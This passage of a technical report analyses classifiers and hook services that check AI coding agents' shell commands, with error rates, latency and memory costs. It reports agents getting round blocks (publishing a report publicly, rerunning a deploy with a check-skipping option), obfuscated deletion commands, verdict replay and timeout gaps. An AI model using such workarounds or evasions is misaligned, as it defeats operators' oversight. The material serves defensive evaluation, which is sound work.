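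Mutual TLS, a form of the encryption behind HTTPS, requires both sides to identify themselves with certificates. Anthropic lists no client certificate setting for HTTP hooks, so an operator would need a hook that runs a local script to make the request. Alternatively, the service could sign each verdict. The signed text should include the request number and the hash of the command, because otherwise an agent could save an old "allow" and replay it.

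The published examples from sh-guard and SafeAI use plain HTTP with no credentials. In its shared mode, SafeAI uses the agent's name in the request to select which rules to apply, so in the set-up shown, any caller that can reach the service can give another agent's name.

### What happens after the verdict

An "allow" may not be final. Claude Code still applies the operator's deny rules, and if several hooks disagree, a denial takes precedence. The service could also return a verdict that alters the command, such as replacing `rm -rf build/` with `rm -rf build/cache/`. The harness should tell the model about the change, or the model may continue as if all of `build/` were gone.

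When the service returns "ask", a person decides whether the action runs, so the safeguard depends on how carefully that person reads the prompt. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, about 5% did. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Outside the experiment, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so people seem to pay more attention to rarer and more substantial questions. In an unattended run, Claude Code treats "ask" as a denial and gives Claude the reason.

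When auto mode denies an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Agents sometimes try to get around obstacles. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. In another case Anthropic describes, an agent's deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent ran the command again with an option to skip the check.

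In tests of ActPlane, agents complied far more often when a refusal came with an explanation, but a detailed explanation can also show an agent how to get around the rule. Auto mode usually gives only a label as the reason, such as `[Data Exfiltration]`.

If the user wants the action after all, they have to name it and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a forced push would overwrite. The approval normally covers one action.

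An agent may also keep trying after it is blocked. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past a classifier, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 27% for three attempts and 88% for twenty. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows why a limit is useful. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The operator can't change these limits.

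When Anthropic first described the system, Claude Code ended an unattended run at the denial limit because there was no user to ask. In Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action does not run, but Claude keeps working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also removes the limit from unattended runs. An operator with a separate service can restore the limit by counting denials for each session. When the count is too high, the service can set the `continue` field in its reply to false, which makes Claude Code stop the agent.

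### An attempt at a common contract

Each of these interfaces has its own fields and verdicts, so an operator who runs several kinds of agent has to write the same policy several times. Microsoft created the Agent Control Specification (ACS), part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, to avoid this. A manifest file lists the policies and the points at which to apply them. The eight available points run from the agent's start to its shutdown, and a shell command is checked at the one just before a tool call.

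At each point, the harness passes ACS a snapshot of everything the policy might need. In the example, the command would be the item under review, and the snapshot would hold the directory, the agents' names and the user's task. ACS can first call a classifier or an LLM judge and add the result as a note. A policy written in a rule language such as Rego or Cedar then determines the verdict. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines the possible verdicts as allow, warn, deny, escalate to a person, and transform. The harness enforces the verdict.

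ACS always returns the same verdict for the same inputs, but those inputs include the LLM judge's answer. If the judge answers differently on a repeat call, the verdict can change, which complicates caching. ACS also keeps no memory between calls, so a count of earlier denials would have to be in the snapshot.

Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* defines verdicts more strictly than context. The harness determines what context goes into the snapshot, so two agents can both follow the specification while only one includes the user's task, and a policy that relies on that field will work only for that agent. ACS also has to treat whatever the harness supplies as accurate. Each verdict has fields for a reason, a message and supporting evidence, but none for the policy version. Microsoft supplies the engine as a library for several programming languages, so running it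 in a separate container requires an additional HTTP layer.

ACS is in public preview at version 0.3.1-beta, and Microsoft warns that details may change. 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* describes a competing project with the same initials, co-created by Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity. That project's verdicts are allow, deny and modify. For now, an operator with several kinds of agent will probably need to write some translation code for each.

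## How the classifier judges a command

The simplest classifier is a list of forbidden text patterns, but it misses many dangerous commands. In *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a list of 22 patterns stopped 17% of 220 dangerous commands. A language model can recognise dangers that nobody listed, but it takes longer and tends to stop more harmless commands. The CARE system combines fixed rules, which settle most commands, with an LLM judge, which receives only some of the doubtful ones.

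CARE receives the command and a few facts about the file system, such as the location of the project folder. It doesn't receive the user's task or the conversation, so its verdict on `rm -rf build/` would be the same whether or not the user had asked to keep the reports. It also judges each command alone, so it can't connect a download with a later command that runs the downloaded file.

### From text to score

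A shell accepts many spellings of the same command. In simplified form, one of the examples from Liu and colleagues is:

```
x=rm; y=-rf; z=/var/log/*; eval "$x $y $z"
```

The shell assembles this line into an `rm -rf` command that deletes the system's logs, even though the text `rm -rf` appears nowhere in it. CARE's first step, normalisation, turns the line into `rm -rf /var/log/*`. It fills in variables, unwraps commands inside `bash -c` and decodes some encoded text, all without running anything. It also keeps the original text so that later steps can check both versions. Claude Code's check for read-only commands once had a similar weakness, which attackers could exploit by disguising spaces and abbreviating options.

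In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) tested a similar checker with and without normalisation on 630 actions, about 95 of them disguised. Switching normalisation off raised the share of dangerous actions that the checker missed from 6.4% to 15.7%.

Next, CARE parses the command into a tree that shows which programs would run, with which arguments, and where their output would go. If parsing fails and the text contains a high-risk word, CARE denies the command. Otherwise it calculates four scores between 0 and 1.

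| Score | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Risky ways of joining commands | 0.05 for an ordinary pipe, 0.90 for `eval`, 1.00 for piping text into a shell |
| Meaning | The kind of program | 0 for `ls`, 0.40 for `curl`, 0.60 for `bash`, 0.75 for `sudo`, 1.00 for erasing a disk |
| Path | The files affected, and whether the command reads or writes them | 0.10 for reading system settings, 0.70 for changing them, 0.85 for reading a stored password |
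| Pattern | Resemblance to a known attack | The rule's confidence, multiplied by a weight for the rule's source |

The meaning score comes from a list of about 250 program names. It goes up when the options or the target make an ordinary program riskier, such as when `chmod` gives everyone access to a file. The path score differs for reads and writes because `cat /etc/os-release`, which prints the system's version, is routine, while adding a line to `/etc/profile` can make code run at every login.

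The pattern score uses 139 rules. Of these, 92 come from MITRE ATT&CK and have a weight of 1.00. Another 31 come from GTFOBins, a public list of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse, and have a weight of 0.85. Liu and colleagues wrote the other 16 and gave them a weight of 0.60. A person reviewing a denial can therefore trace it to a particular rule and its source.

CARE combines the four scores in a weighted sum:

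```
score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure
```

The classifier allows a command that scores below 0.15, denies one that scores 0.35 or more, and treats anything in between as doubtful. The score is a weighted sum, not a probability, so 0.30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of harm. Liu and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds on one set of commands and later tested the classifier on a separate set.

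Here are two commands and the scores Liu and colleagues published for them. The first copies a finished program to another machine, and the second is the disguised deletion.

| | `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/` | `rm -rf /var/log/*`, hidden with `eval` |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Path | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pattern | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Structure | 0 | 0.90 |
| Weighted sum | 0.12 + 0 + 0.225 + 0 = 0.345 | 0.285 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.975 |
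| Result of the rules | Doubtful | Deny |
| Final verdict | Allow, after the LLM judge | Deny |

The copy scores close to the denial threshold because attackers also use `rsync` to move stolen data. The command doesn't show whether `gpu01` belongs to the user's company.

With these weights, no single score can cause a denial, since meaning, path and pattern can each add at most 0.30. For example, `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints a cloud password, has a path score of 0.85. If its other scores are zero, its total is 0.255, which makes the command only doubtful. CARE therefore has a second set of rules for doubtful commands. It denies them without sending them to the judge if they touch a secret, write to a protected path, match a strong rule from a public catalogue, or have a high meaning score in a dangerous category.

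The LLM judge receives the rest, along with the score and the names of the rules that matched. It must answer with one word, safe or dangerous, and is instructed to choose dangerous when unsure. The published values for `bash cleanup.sh` sum to 0.18, so this command would go to the judge. But the judge doesn't receive the contents of the script, so it would have little information to base its answer on.

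A program missing from CARE's list gets a meaning score of 0.35, which adds 0.105 to the sum. If the command shows no other sign of danger, CARE allows it. An agent could therefore compile its own deletion tool under a new name and run it without being blocked.

### CARE against other checkers

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands. The 220 dangerous ones came mostly from two public collections of attacks, and the 329 harmless ones came mostly from a collection of everyday shell commands. The researchers also ran the same commands through a general language model used as a judge and through three models built to moderate text.

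| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |
| CARE without its LLM judge | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| LLM judge for every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian 2B (IBM) | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 39.55% | 1.22% | 50.23 ms |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B (OpenAI) | 30.00% | 1.82% | 459.89 ms |

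The models ran on a local server with powerful graphics processors, so calling a classifier over a network would take longer. CARE's times also varied widely around the mean. Half of the commands took 0.24 milliseconds or less, but the slowest 1% took about 50 milliseconds because they went to the judge.

CARE's rules decided most commands without the judge. They marked 117 commands as doubtful, denied 94 of these, and sent the other 23 to the judge, which denied 20 and allowed three harmless `rsync` copies. This reduced false alarms from six to three, a difference small enough to be chance. The judge could not raise the detection rate because it never received the 53 dangerous commands that the rules had allowed.

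An operator can stop more of those by reducing the lower threshold, but false positives rise sharply. In the version without a judge, moving the lower threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised the detection rate to 96.82% and the false-positive rate to 23.10%. One likely reason is that every unfamiliar program scores at least 0.105, so a threshold of 0.10 stops them all. Raising the threshold to 0.20 cut the detection rate to 65% and prevented no false positives.

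The meaning and path scores matter most for detection. Without the meaning score, the detection rate fell from 75.91% to 42.27%, and without the path score it fell to 52.73%. Removing the pattern rules lowered the detection rate to 60.91% but also cut false alarms to 0.30%. Removing the structure score made little difference.

### Why text moderation transfers poorly

Among the text-moderation models, Granite Guardian blocked nearly half of the harmless commands, while Llama Guard 3 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard missed most of the dangerous ones. Their makers trained them mainly to recognise harmful writing, such as threats or advice on committing a crime. But a command can be dangerous because of an option, a path or the way it connects two programs, even if it contains no hostile language, as in `rm -rf /var/log/*`.

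Yang argues that Llama Guard's verdict on `rm -rf /` depends on the text around the command, although the deletion is irreversible whatever the text. Occasional refusals of harmless questions are a nuisance in a chatbot, but an agent may need dozens of commands for one task, and a checker that keeps refusing them makes the agent useless.

A classifier's accuracy depends on its set-up as well as its model. When Yang tested NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, 96.2% of harmless actions failed the check. Liu and colleagues used the same toolkit with a different model and different instructions, and only 7.60% of harmless commands failed. They also tested a general-purpose model as the judge. Replacing an instruction to follow "standard safety guidelines" with a list of specific dangers raised its detection rate from 63% to 67% and cut its false alarm rate from 17% to 11%.

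Liu and colleagues gave the moderation models no such list and ran them with their makers' standard templates. This may have been unfair to GPT-OSS-Safeguard in particular, because OpenAI built it to apply a policy that the developer writes. It might do much better with a policy about shell commands. An operator who wants to use one of these models should at least write such a policy and test the model with it on commands.

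### False alarms over several turns

A single false alarm may matter little if the agent finds another way to do the task. To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues gave an agent up to five turns on each of 300 harmless tasks, such as counting the different browsers recorded in a web server's log.

| Checker | Tasks completed | Commands denied | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.33% | 0 | 1.69 |
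| CARE | 65.33% | 4 | 1.70 |
| CARE without its LLM judge | 64.33% | 16 | 1.74 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.33% | 45 | 1.81 |
| LLM judge for every command | 57.67% | 176 | 2.11 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 57.33% | 87 | 1.96 |
| Granite Guardian | 49.33% | 529 | 2.86 |

The agent completed almost as many tasks with CARE as with no checker. With Granite Guardian, it completed about a quarter fewer, and it often replaced a blocked command with another that Granite Guardian also blocked. These tasks were short, however. In a job of several hundred commands, even a low false-positive rate would produce several interruptions.

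### Weaker results on outside data

CARE did worse on commands from other sources. Liu and colleagues tested it on three more collections, each paired with an equal number of harmless commands. For the first two, the detection rates below are calculated from the false-positive rates and F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms.

| Dangerous commands | CARE: detected | CARE: false alarms | LLM judge: detected | LLM judge: false alarms |
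|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 misuses of ordinary programs (GTFOBins) | 59% | 13% | 88% | 23% |
| 123 published exploits (Exploit-DB) | 54% | 8% | 72% | 22% |
| 250 disguised commands | 91% | 12% | 98% | 25% |

CARE's false-positive rate rose from under 1% to between 8% and 13%. This was partly by design, since nearly a third of the harmless commands in the pool contained risky-looking text, such as the `rm` in a command that deletes temporary files. Coding agents routinely run such commands, so the higher rates may be closer to what an operator would see.

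The choice of test also affects the ranking. The list of 22 patterns stopped only 17% of the dangerous commands in the main test. On the published exploits, it stopped about 70%, with fewer than 2% false alarms. It beat CARE there because published exploits tend to repeat a few stock phrases. An operator should therefore test a classifier on commands from their own agents before trusting a published detection rate.

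In a final test, a language model wrote 600 commands in response to requests for attacks, and Liu and colleagues ran them in an isolated container. Their measure of realised harm, the share of commands that ran successfully, was 74.83% with no checker, 52.50% with full CARE, and 37.33% when CARE ran without its judge.

The version without a judge did better because it blocks every doubtful command. In the full version, the judge released 92 of those commands, and 91 ran successfully. The judge was Qwen3-Coder-30B, the same model that had written the attacks, which may explain why it released so many. The version without a judge looks like the better choice where attacks are the main worry, since it caused only 12 more denials than full CARE across the 300 harmless tasks.

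Granite Guardian had the lowest realised harm, at 26.33%, but it blocked more than half of the harmless commands in the three outside collections.

### Judges that relax and judges that tighten

CARE's judge can release a command that the rules found doubtful, but it can't stop one that the rules allowed. Yang tried the opposite in AgentTrust, which has 170 rules and an optional LLM judge. If the rules block an action, it stays blocked. Otherwise the judge gives its own verdict, and the stricter of the two applies.

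On 300 test actions, the rules alone missed 5.4% of the dangerous ones and flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. Adding the judge reduced misses to 0.8% but raised false alarms to 9.0%. Yang found that the judge tended to flag routine commands, such as copying files to a test server, because it had no information about the project's trusted machines.

AgentTrust's low miss rates warrant some caution, because Yang wrote both the rules and the test actions. In the larger test of 630 actions, Yang also added rules after seeing which actions got through. The direction in which a judge changes the error rates is more informative. A judge that can only make verdicts stricter reduces misses but adds false alarms, and one that can only relax them does the reverse.

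The stricter arrangement also takes more time, since the judge has to examine every command that the rules don't block. In an early trial, Yang consulted the judge only when the rules were inconclusive. This kept about 80% of the stricter arrangement's reduction in misses and added only about 30% as many false alarms.

### Auto mode's two stages

Claude Code's auto mode also uses a second check that can only relax the first, but both checks are language models. It skips both checks for tools that only read, edits to files inside the project, and actions that match the user's own narrow permission rules. It ignores broad rules, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let an agent do almost anything unchecked. Other shell commands go to the classifier.

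In the first stage, a model answers only yes or no to whether the command should be blocked, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the command runs. If it answers yes, the second stage gives the model the same information and asks it to reason before deciding. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

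The prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or skipping a review, followed by exceptions and instructions for interpreting the user's wishes. The model is meant to judge a command by its effect rather than its appearance, and to treat a chain of commands as one action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion. CARE can't make that judgement because it never receives the user's words.

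Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by staff: harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude went too far: actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged the user's consent, so better knowledge of shell commands would not have helped much.

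The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls auto mode a clear improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review every action.

### Newer tests of auto mode

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions have started in auto mode by default on every plan since version 2.1.283. When Anthropic announced the change in August 2026, it published several new results but no new false-positive rate for real use.

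In the experiment where paid testers refused only 13.6% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Because the commands were meant to be obvious, this result doesn't replace the 17% miss rate for the subtler cases in which Claude went too far.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports auto mode but doesn't prove it caused the difference, because people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

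A test of prompt injection provides less evidence about the classifier, because the three Claude models tested resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded when the permission checks were off, and none succeeded in auto mode.

Two independent tests are less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately vague requests, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. Of the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 31.9% of those that did not. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these results with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous. They also ran the test in April, before Anthropic made some of its improvements.

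Another 37% of the actions in that test never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. For instance, when the command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent edited the file that listed the jobs. It was not trying to evade the check. A classifier that examines only shell commands has the same gap if the agent also has a tool for editing files.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences on general tool calls, such as payments and messages, rather than shell commands. The defences received many calls that the task didn't need, with harmful calls given more weight. Auto mode allowed 30% of these calls by weight, while the other four allowed 8% to 13%. But auto mode refused at most 2.5% of the calls that a task was entitled to make, while the others refused 5% to 40%. These results fit auto mode's purpose, which is to block dangerous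 actions while letting other work continue. An operator who wants each agent to have only the access its task requires needs stricter rules as well.

Reports from customers are harder to interpret. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a technology company, included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier works. But if auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 26 such calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so false alarms alone could produce the figure.

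### When dangerous commands are rare

Two in five commands in CARE's main test were dangerous. In ordinary work the share is probably far smaller, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose that agents propose 100,000 commands and 100 of them are dangerous. At its measured rates, CARE would stop about 76 of the 100. It would also stop 0.91% of the 99,900 harmless commands, which is about 909. The share of alarms that are real is

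```
76 / (76 + 909) = 7.7%
```

so about twelve out of thirteen alarms would be false. The same calculation for the other checkers gives:

| Checker | Dangerous commands stopped | Harmless commands stopped | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 76 | 909 | 7.7% |
| CARE without its LLM judge | 76 | 1,818 | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40 | 1,219 | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 30 | 1,818 | 1.6% |
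| LLM judge for every command | 67 | 11,239 | 0.6% |
| Granite Guardian | 82 | 45,854 | 0.2% |

Granite Guardian has the highest detection rate, but it would stop more than 500 harmless commands for each dangerous one it caught. If Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4% and miss rate of 17% both applied here, auto mode would stop about 83 dangerous commands and 400 harmless ones. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different sets of actions.

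The false-alarm count for CARE is also imprecise, because its false-positive rate comes from three mistakes in 329 harmless commands. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.3% to 2.6%, or 300 to 2,600 false alarms per 100,000 harmless commands. At the rates from the outside collections, there would be between 8,000 and 13,000.

The share of CARE's alarms that are real depends heavily on how common dangerous commands are. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 1% of commands are dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would then stop 76 dangerous ones and about 90 harmless ones, so nearly half of the alarms would be real. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, CARE's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, a twelfth of its measured value, for half of the alarms to be real.

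How much the false alarms matter depends on whether the agent or a person has to handle them. If the service denies a command and leaves the agent to find another way, 909 false alarms in 100,000 commands may be tolerable, and the five-turn test suggests that the agent would usually succeed. If each alarm goes to a person, that person has to find the 76 dangerous commands among 985 alarms, and people already approve nearly every permission prompt they get.

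An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, built an early version of such a service before auto mode existed. According to Vorwerck, a hook sent each action to a small model, which approved about 90% of them and passed the sensitive ones to a person on Slack. At that rate, people would have to review about 10,000 of every 100,000 commands. Nuro now uses auto mode and blocks the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletions, with fixed rules. These rules work without human review, but they also block recursive deletions that a user wants.

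## Speed and cost of one classifier per agent or one for all

A classifier that uses only fixed rules can finish in well under a millisecond, so sending the request over a network may take longer than the check itself. A language model takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so the network delay hardly matters, but each copy of the model needs many gigabytes of memory. For an operator with many agents, saving memory is usually a better reason than speed to share the model.

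### The delay for one command

A request travels to the classifier and back (the network hop), waits if the classifier is busy (the queue) and goes through the fixed rules (the static check). Some commands then go on to a slower LLM judge. The average delay is

```
delay = network hop + queue + static check + (share escalated × judge time)
```

where the share escalated is the fraction of commands that reach the judge.

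The timings that Liu and colleagues published for CARE allow a test of this formula. CARE's static check took 0.34 milliseconds on average, and 23 of the 549 commands went to the judge. A judge that handled every command took 45.9 milliseconds. The rules and the model ran on the same server, so the hop and the queue should be close to zero:

```
0.34 + (23/549 × 45.9) = 2.26 ms
```

The measured average was 2.32 milliseconds.

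That average combines a fast majority with the slow 4% that reach the judge, so faster rules would do nothing for the tail latency.

The share of commands escalated to the judge also varies with the agent's work. When Liu and colleagues ran CARE on single commands for harmless tasks, the average delay was 1.00 millisecond, which implies that about 2% of the commands reached the judge. On outside data, the average delay was 11.92 milliseconds. The judge was slower there, at about 150 milliseconds per command, so the formula gives a share of about 8%.

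The next table adds a network hop of 1 millisecond, an assumed figure, to four of the published times.

| Check | Time without a hop | Time with a hop | Hop's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE's rules alone | 0.34 ms | 1.34 ms | 75% |
| CARE with its judge | 2.32 ms | 3.32 ms | 30% |
| LLM judge for every command | 45.90 ms | 46.90 ms | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 459.89 ms | 460.89 ms | 0.2% |

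The hop makes the rules four times slower, but it would add little to the time an agent takes for each step. A call to a language model typically takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds, according to Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026), and an agent makes at least one such call before each step. For an agent that runs 500 commands a day, the hop would add half a second of delay a day, compared with 23 seconds for an LLM judge that checks every command and nearly four minutes for GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

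### Measurements from a gateway

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the single gateway that PayPal's staff and applications use to send requests to language models. The gateway serves more than 12,000 developers and handles about 200 billion tokens a day. It controls which models a caller may use and how much they may spend. It doesn't judge shell commands, so its speed is only indirect evidence of how fast a classifier service would be.

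The gateway works much like an enforcement point that waits for a classifier service. It uses Envoy, an open-source proxy, which holds each request while a separate program, the control service, checks it. The control service identifies the caller, applies the policy and fetches the credential for the model's provider. Envoy then forwards the request.

In a benchmark, two copies of the gateway, each with four virtual processors, handled 2,257 requests a second. The gateway added 4 milliseconds to the median request and 11 to the slowest 1%, and no request failed. The delays were the same at half the load and changed by at most a millisecond with four copies instead of two. This suggests that the gateway adds a fixed delay to each request, with little or no queueing.

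The 4 milliseconds include identifying the caller, looking up the model, obtaining a credential and rewriting the request, so a bare network hop would take less. On the other hand, several features of the benchmark made the gateway's job easier than in production:

- All the simulated users shared one credential, so the control service already had the result of the identity check in memory.
- The program that generated the requests ran in the same cluster as the gateway.
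- The measurement stopped when the model's reply began, which left out the work of processing the reply.

Sasidharan and colleagues didn't test the gateway above 2,262 requests a second, so the benchmark doesn't show when queues would start to form.

A model's streamed reply can arrive in thousands of pieces, and a thousand round trips to a separate service at 1 millisecond each would add a second. PayPal therefore translates the pieces and counts the tokens inside Envoy, and uses its separate control service for decisions about the request as a whole. A proxy that checks tool calls in the reply can similarly assemble each call itself and contact the classifier once, when the call is complete.

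### Measurements from service meshes

Checks outside the application add more overhead in service meshes. Mostafaei and Van Liempd found that Cilium added very little delay when the kernel checked only addresses and ports. When an Envoy proxy also read each HTTP request, latency and processor use roughly tripled. The extra parsing caused 62% to 77% of the added latency.

The delay for an agent would probably be much smaller than this. In a mesh, one user click can set off a chain of calls between services, each with its own proxy, and the delays add up. A shell command needs only one check. Parsing also adds less overhead, because a classifier has to parse the command wherever it runs. The threefold increase is a ratio, so it can't be used as the network hop's delay in the formula.

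Mostafaei and Van Liempd then compared MESHLIB, which checks requests inside the application, with Istio, Linkerd and ordinary Cilium. They ran a train-booking application with 126 access rules across 37 services. MESHLIB had the lowest latency, followed by ordinary Cilium. Istio and Linkerd, which put a proxy beside every service, were slower. MESHLIB's advantage over ordinary Cilium was larger among the slowest 1% of requests than on average.

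The size of the benefit is less certain. Mostafaei and Van Liempd tried to isolate the time the mesh adds by subtracting the application's processing time from the total, but the results were too noisy to show a clear trend. They ran everything on one machine, and the application's database became overloaded at about 100 requests a second, a small fraction of the load in PayPal's test. MESHLIB used the most memory, but only by a few hundred megabytes out of roughly 27 gigabytes. The library exists only for Java, so an agent written in Python or TypeScript couldn't use it.

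A company can also put the proxies in a central pool. Mostafaei and Van Liempd cite Canal Mesh, which does this and so needs fewer resources for each service, but requests make more network hops and the services are less isolated from one another. A classifier shared by all agents involves the same tradeoff.

### Microsoft's claim of under 0.1 milliseconds

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* states that the toolkit's policy engine responds in less than 0.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Microsoft's benchmark supports that figure only for rules that run inside the agent's own process, since Microsoft describes the test environment as "in-process only, no I/O, no network".

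| What ran before the action | Median | Slowest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rules only | 0.009 ms | 0.032 ms |
| Policy rules, trust score, privilege check and audit log | 0.069 ms | 0.416 ms |

With every layer switched on, the slowest 1% of actions exceed the advertised limit by a factor of four. The audit log, which uses a chain of hashes to reveal tampering, takes up most of the time. Increasing the number of rules from one to 100 has little effect, raising the median from 0.005 to 0.019 milliseconds. The benchmark doesn't include a language model, so its results don't apply to a classifier that has to interpret a command's purpose.

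The evidence on the sidecar version is much weaker. In the talk abstract *Governing AI Agents at Runtime*, Siddique promises to demonstrate the sidecar for OpenClaw and show that policy evaluation stays under 5 milliseconds. That limit is 50 times the advertised one, though the abstract doesn't make clear whether the 5 milliseconds include the trip to the sidecar. Microsoft's *Securing OpenClaw with the Agent Governance Toolkit* shows an average latency of 2.4 milliseconds, but the figure comes from a sample of the service's output, not a benchmark.

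Microsoft's example reserves a quarter of a processor core and 256 mebibytes of memory for each sidecar, and allows each to use up to twice as much. Two hundred sidecars would therefore reserve 50 cores and 50 gibibytes of memory, even if most of the sidecars were idle. Microsoft also offers a central version for operators who want one installation for many agents. It consists of a gateway, a trust engine, a policy server and an audit collector. The sidecar version is simpler because it needs no database.

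OpenClaw doesn't call the sidecar automatically, so the operator has to add code that sends each action to it. The example mounts a folder of policy files in the sidecar, but Microsoft still lists loading policies from that folder as unfinished work. An operator who copies the example could therefore have a sidecar that runs normally but enforces none of the operator's rules.

### Memory for 200 agents

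Rules take up little memory, so an operator can afford a copy for every agent. This isn't true of language models. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, needs 16 gigabytes for the parameters alone. If 200 agents each have their own copy, the total is

```
200 × 8 billion × 2 bytes = 3.2 terabytes
```

That would fill 40 80-gigabyte graphics processors, not counting the working memory a model needs for each request. CARE's judge has 30 billion parameters, and 200 copies would need about 12 terabytes.

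Nearly all of this memory would sit idle. Suppose the 200 agents run 100,000 commands a day between them. Spread evenly, that is

```
100,000 / 86,400 seconds = 1.2 commands a second
```

In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, took about 50 milliseconds per command. It missed most of the dangerous commands, so it is useful here only as a guide to speed. At that speed, one copy handling one command at a time can check about 20 commands a second, and a load of 1.2 commands a second would keep it busy 6% of the time. If each agent had its own copy, each copy would handle 500 commands a day and be busy for 25 seconds.

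An operator can also reduce memory use without sharing one model across the network. Storing each parameter in 4 bits cuts the total from 3.2 terabytes to 0.8, though it may change the classifier's accuracy. The operator can instead run one copy per machine, like Cilium's shared proxy. If the 200 agents run on 20 machines, 20 copies need 320 gigabytes, and requests never leave the machine. But every machine then needs suitable hardware, which is still idle most of the time.

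Sharing a classifier can also save computation. An LLM judge starts every check with the same long instructions, and a server can cache the result of processing them and reuse it for the next agent. PayPal's gateway arranges requests to use this kind of cache, and in its best workloads up to 96% of the input came from it. Those workloads were coding agents with long, repetitive conversations, so a judge that checks short commands might save less.

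### Peaks, queues and sub-agents

Agents don't spread their commands evenly over the day. A shared model needs enough spare capacity for the busiest periods, because waiting times rise steeply as it approaches its limit. If commands arrive at random and each takes the same time, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait for one copy:

```
wait = (share of time busy × time per command) / (2 × (1 − share of time busy))
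```

For a model that takes 50 milliseconds per command, the results are:

| Commands a second | When this might happen | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100,000 commands spread over 24 hours | 6% | 1.5 ms |
| 3.5 | The same commands within 8 hours | 17% | 5 ms |
| 11.6 | Ten times the 24-hour average | 58% | 35 ms |
| 18 | Close to the limit | 90% | 225 ms |

At ten times the average rate, a second copy would cut the wait from 35 milliseconds to about 3. Two copies would need 32 gigabytes, 1% of the memory that 200 copies would need. Real servers can often be faster than the times in the table, because a graphics processor can work on several requests at once. They can also be slower. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the same judge took three times as long on some sets of commands as on others.

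The calculation assumes that commands arrive independently, but sub-agents often start together. If an agent starts 20 sub-agents and they all propose a command at once, a single copy takes a second to work through the queue. If all 200 agents propose a command at once, perhaps because a scheduled job starts them together, the last one waits ten seconds. The queue can't grow much beyond that if each agent waits for a verdict before proposing another command, but retries can lengthen it if an enforcement point times out and resends a request that is still in the queue.

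A long queue can also let commands run unchecked. If an operator cut Claude Code's ten-minute time limit for hooks to five seconds to keep agents moving, about half of the 200 commands in the midnight example would exceed the limit and, under the default settings, run without a check.

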